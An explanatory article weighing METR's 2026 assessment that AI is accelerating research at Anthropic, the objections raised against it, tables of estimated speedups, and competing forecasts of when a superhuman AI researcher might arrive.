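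METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The acceleration also began around when Claude became able to write code for hours by itself, which is consistent with AI being the cause. By Anthropic's own count, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026. By August it did about a quarter, under human supervision.

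METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what drives the speedup would help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, which is itself uncertain.

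McCandlish also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR heard that Claude speeds up research mainly as an assistant. Research could therefore move twice as fast even if AI is weak at the most important decisions, because people still make them.

METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, chips or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It wasn't confident, because its view changed several times as it received more information. The redacted report on these bottlenecks would probably be the best available evidence on what limits research.

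The benchmarks measure tasks with clear answers, where AI improves fastest, so the index may exaggerate the gain in messier work. It can also miss real gains. METR pointed out that AI's mathematics scores hadn't accelerated much in a year when AI was settling famous open problems.

In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's own warning threshold of two years' progress in one year. Anthropic's August report had put the speedup below 2. METR got 1.97 from the company's private numbers, a figure too close to 2 to be reassuring. Anthropic later said it had crossed the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models.

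### How much of the speedup AI caused

Rodriguez had seen no stronger objection to METR's estimate than the one from the philosopher Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for the jump, Ord found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR also got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. This could be because Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than theirs.

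Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. This is a fair answer, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR.

Tadepalli accepted that Anthropic had accelerated but questioned how much of the acceleration was due to AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research compute doubles the speed of software progress. Doubling labour alone would make progress only 1.46 times as fast, so AI's share of the increase would be 46%. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that is different from research compute. Tadepalli was reasoning from incentives, though, and had no figures for the chips Anthropic's researchers actually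 used.

To get the speedup due to AI, multiply the part of the total above 1 by AI's share:

| Total speedup | AI's share | Speedup due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (Ord) | 50% | 1.2 |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 80% | 1.3 |
| 1.9 (METR) | 50% | 1.45 |
| 1.9 (METR) | 80% | 1.7 |
| 3 (METR's upper figure) | 80% | 2.6 |

If Ord and Tadepalli are both right, AI progresses about 1.2 times as fast, which isn't much faster than Greenblatt expected for 2026.

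### From 1.7 to a superhuman researcher in 2027

Lifland and colleagues used the table's figure of 1.7 for their revised forecast on November 10. That figure put AI's contribution five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, the group had forecast less than a 4% chance of a speedup this large by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive.

A company whose progress goes 1.7 times faster needs staff who are much more than 1.7 times as productive. Suppose software accounts for half of progress and the other half, from more chips, grows at its old pace. Software must then improve 2.4 times as fast:

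0.5 + 0.5 × 2.4 = 1.7

Under Greenblatt's formula, this requires about 4.9 times as much labour if research compute stays the same. That is well above Greenblatt's figure of 1.7 from a few months earlier, and between the 4 and 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. Either AI had become much more useful since the summer, or something besides AI labour contributed more than METR thought.

Under the forecast's informal definition, a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) exists roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than have a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. An AI with poor judgement might qualify if its coding and speed more than made up for it, even though the company would do better still by keeping a few good scientists. This makes an SAR in 2027 easier to reach than one that must match the best researcher at every skill that could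 be a bottleneck.

The group tried several ways of forecasting its arrival:

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent pace of progress in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in uplift from each point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
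| Use Tom Davidson's simplified model, assuming software alone can sustain an acceleration | During 2027 |
| Use only AI Futures Model simulations with a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods don't include any further speedup of AI development from AI itself, so the forecasters consider them cautious in that respect. The last method includes this speedup and also assumes better research taste today. Its date becomes later if the simulations must also match a speedup of 1.2 in May.

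The agreement among the dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because nearly all the methods depend on Anthropic's scores, its staff's reports or METR's reading of both. One error could therefore shift most of the dates together. The last method discards nearly all of the model's simulations and uses the few that remain. If the model missed because of a flaw rather than chance, those few may be unreliable too. The group offered several possible reasons for the model's error but couldn't settle on one.

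The first method also assumes that research taste will keep improving with measured progress. *TasteVal* supports this assumption for short experiments, but Fable 5's poor result in judging research proposals is evidence against it. If judgement improves more slowly than benchmark scores, the company could have superb coding AIs at the end of 2027 and still prefer a team of excellent human scientists.

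Forecasts changed a great deal during 2026. In April, AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median for an automated coder had moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. By August, that median was January 2030. In November, Lifland's median for an SAR, which can do everything an automated coder can and more, moved from about 2030 to 2027. Because this forecast moved three years in three months, it could move back just as quickly.

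Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. He said he had been seriously wrong and that METR's findings made superintelligence within one to two years seem much more likely to him. Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three.

### What each forecaster expects to see next

If Lifland and colleagues are right, AI's contribution should grow quickly in early 2027 and human researchers should become unnecessary by the end of the year. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. A speedup that stayed near 1.7 through the spring would be strong evidence against their forecast.

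In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam expects AI to keep doing worse on real work than on benchmarks. He used data from inside AI companies on the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a person would take. After an adjustment for unclear instructions and broken tools, that length was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's. AI 2027's estimates were more than 100 times too high.

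Some of this gap was predictable, because METR times its benchmark tasks with generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A constant 33-fold gap would put progress only five doublings behind the forecasts, or about 20 months if task lengths double every four months. Naam's stronger point is that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted, so the delay is getting longer.

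If an SAR must complete month-long projects at the same success rate, the task length AI can handle would have to double more than nine times from 16 minutes to reach that level by the end of 2027. That is one doubling every six or seven weeks for about 14 months. Naam would expect much slower progress.

AI can still speed up research a lot by doing short tasks. If an AI succeeds at an hour-long experiment 30% of the time, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 97% of the time. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues were finding very promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. As Newman noted, this works only when success is easy to recognize, so judgement still limits the rest of the work. Naam's data and METR's estimate can therefore both be right for a company where people still do the judging.

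OpenAI's results in November are harder to reconcile with a general acceleration. Mother Jones reported that they showed only a small increase in the models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. Yet many OpenAI employees were using AI resources worth tens of thousands of dollars a day. Anthropic's pace should now fall back towards OpenAI's if Anthropic was partly catching up, whereas OpenAI's pace should soon rise if AI is driving the acceleration.

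In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a growing gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep producing new proofs and benchmark records while improving more slowly at work that nobody can score automatically. They also expect human and organizational change to determine how quickly AI has effects. They take automated AI research seriously, so its arrival wouldn't refute their view, but rapid gains in open-ended judgement would be much harder for them to explain.

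Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters are right to expect AI sooner, but worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, partly because small differences in how fast exponential progress accelerates can shift the date a lot. If nobody slows development down, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to an SAR by the end of 2028.
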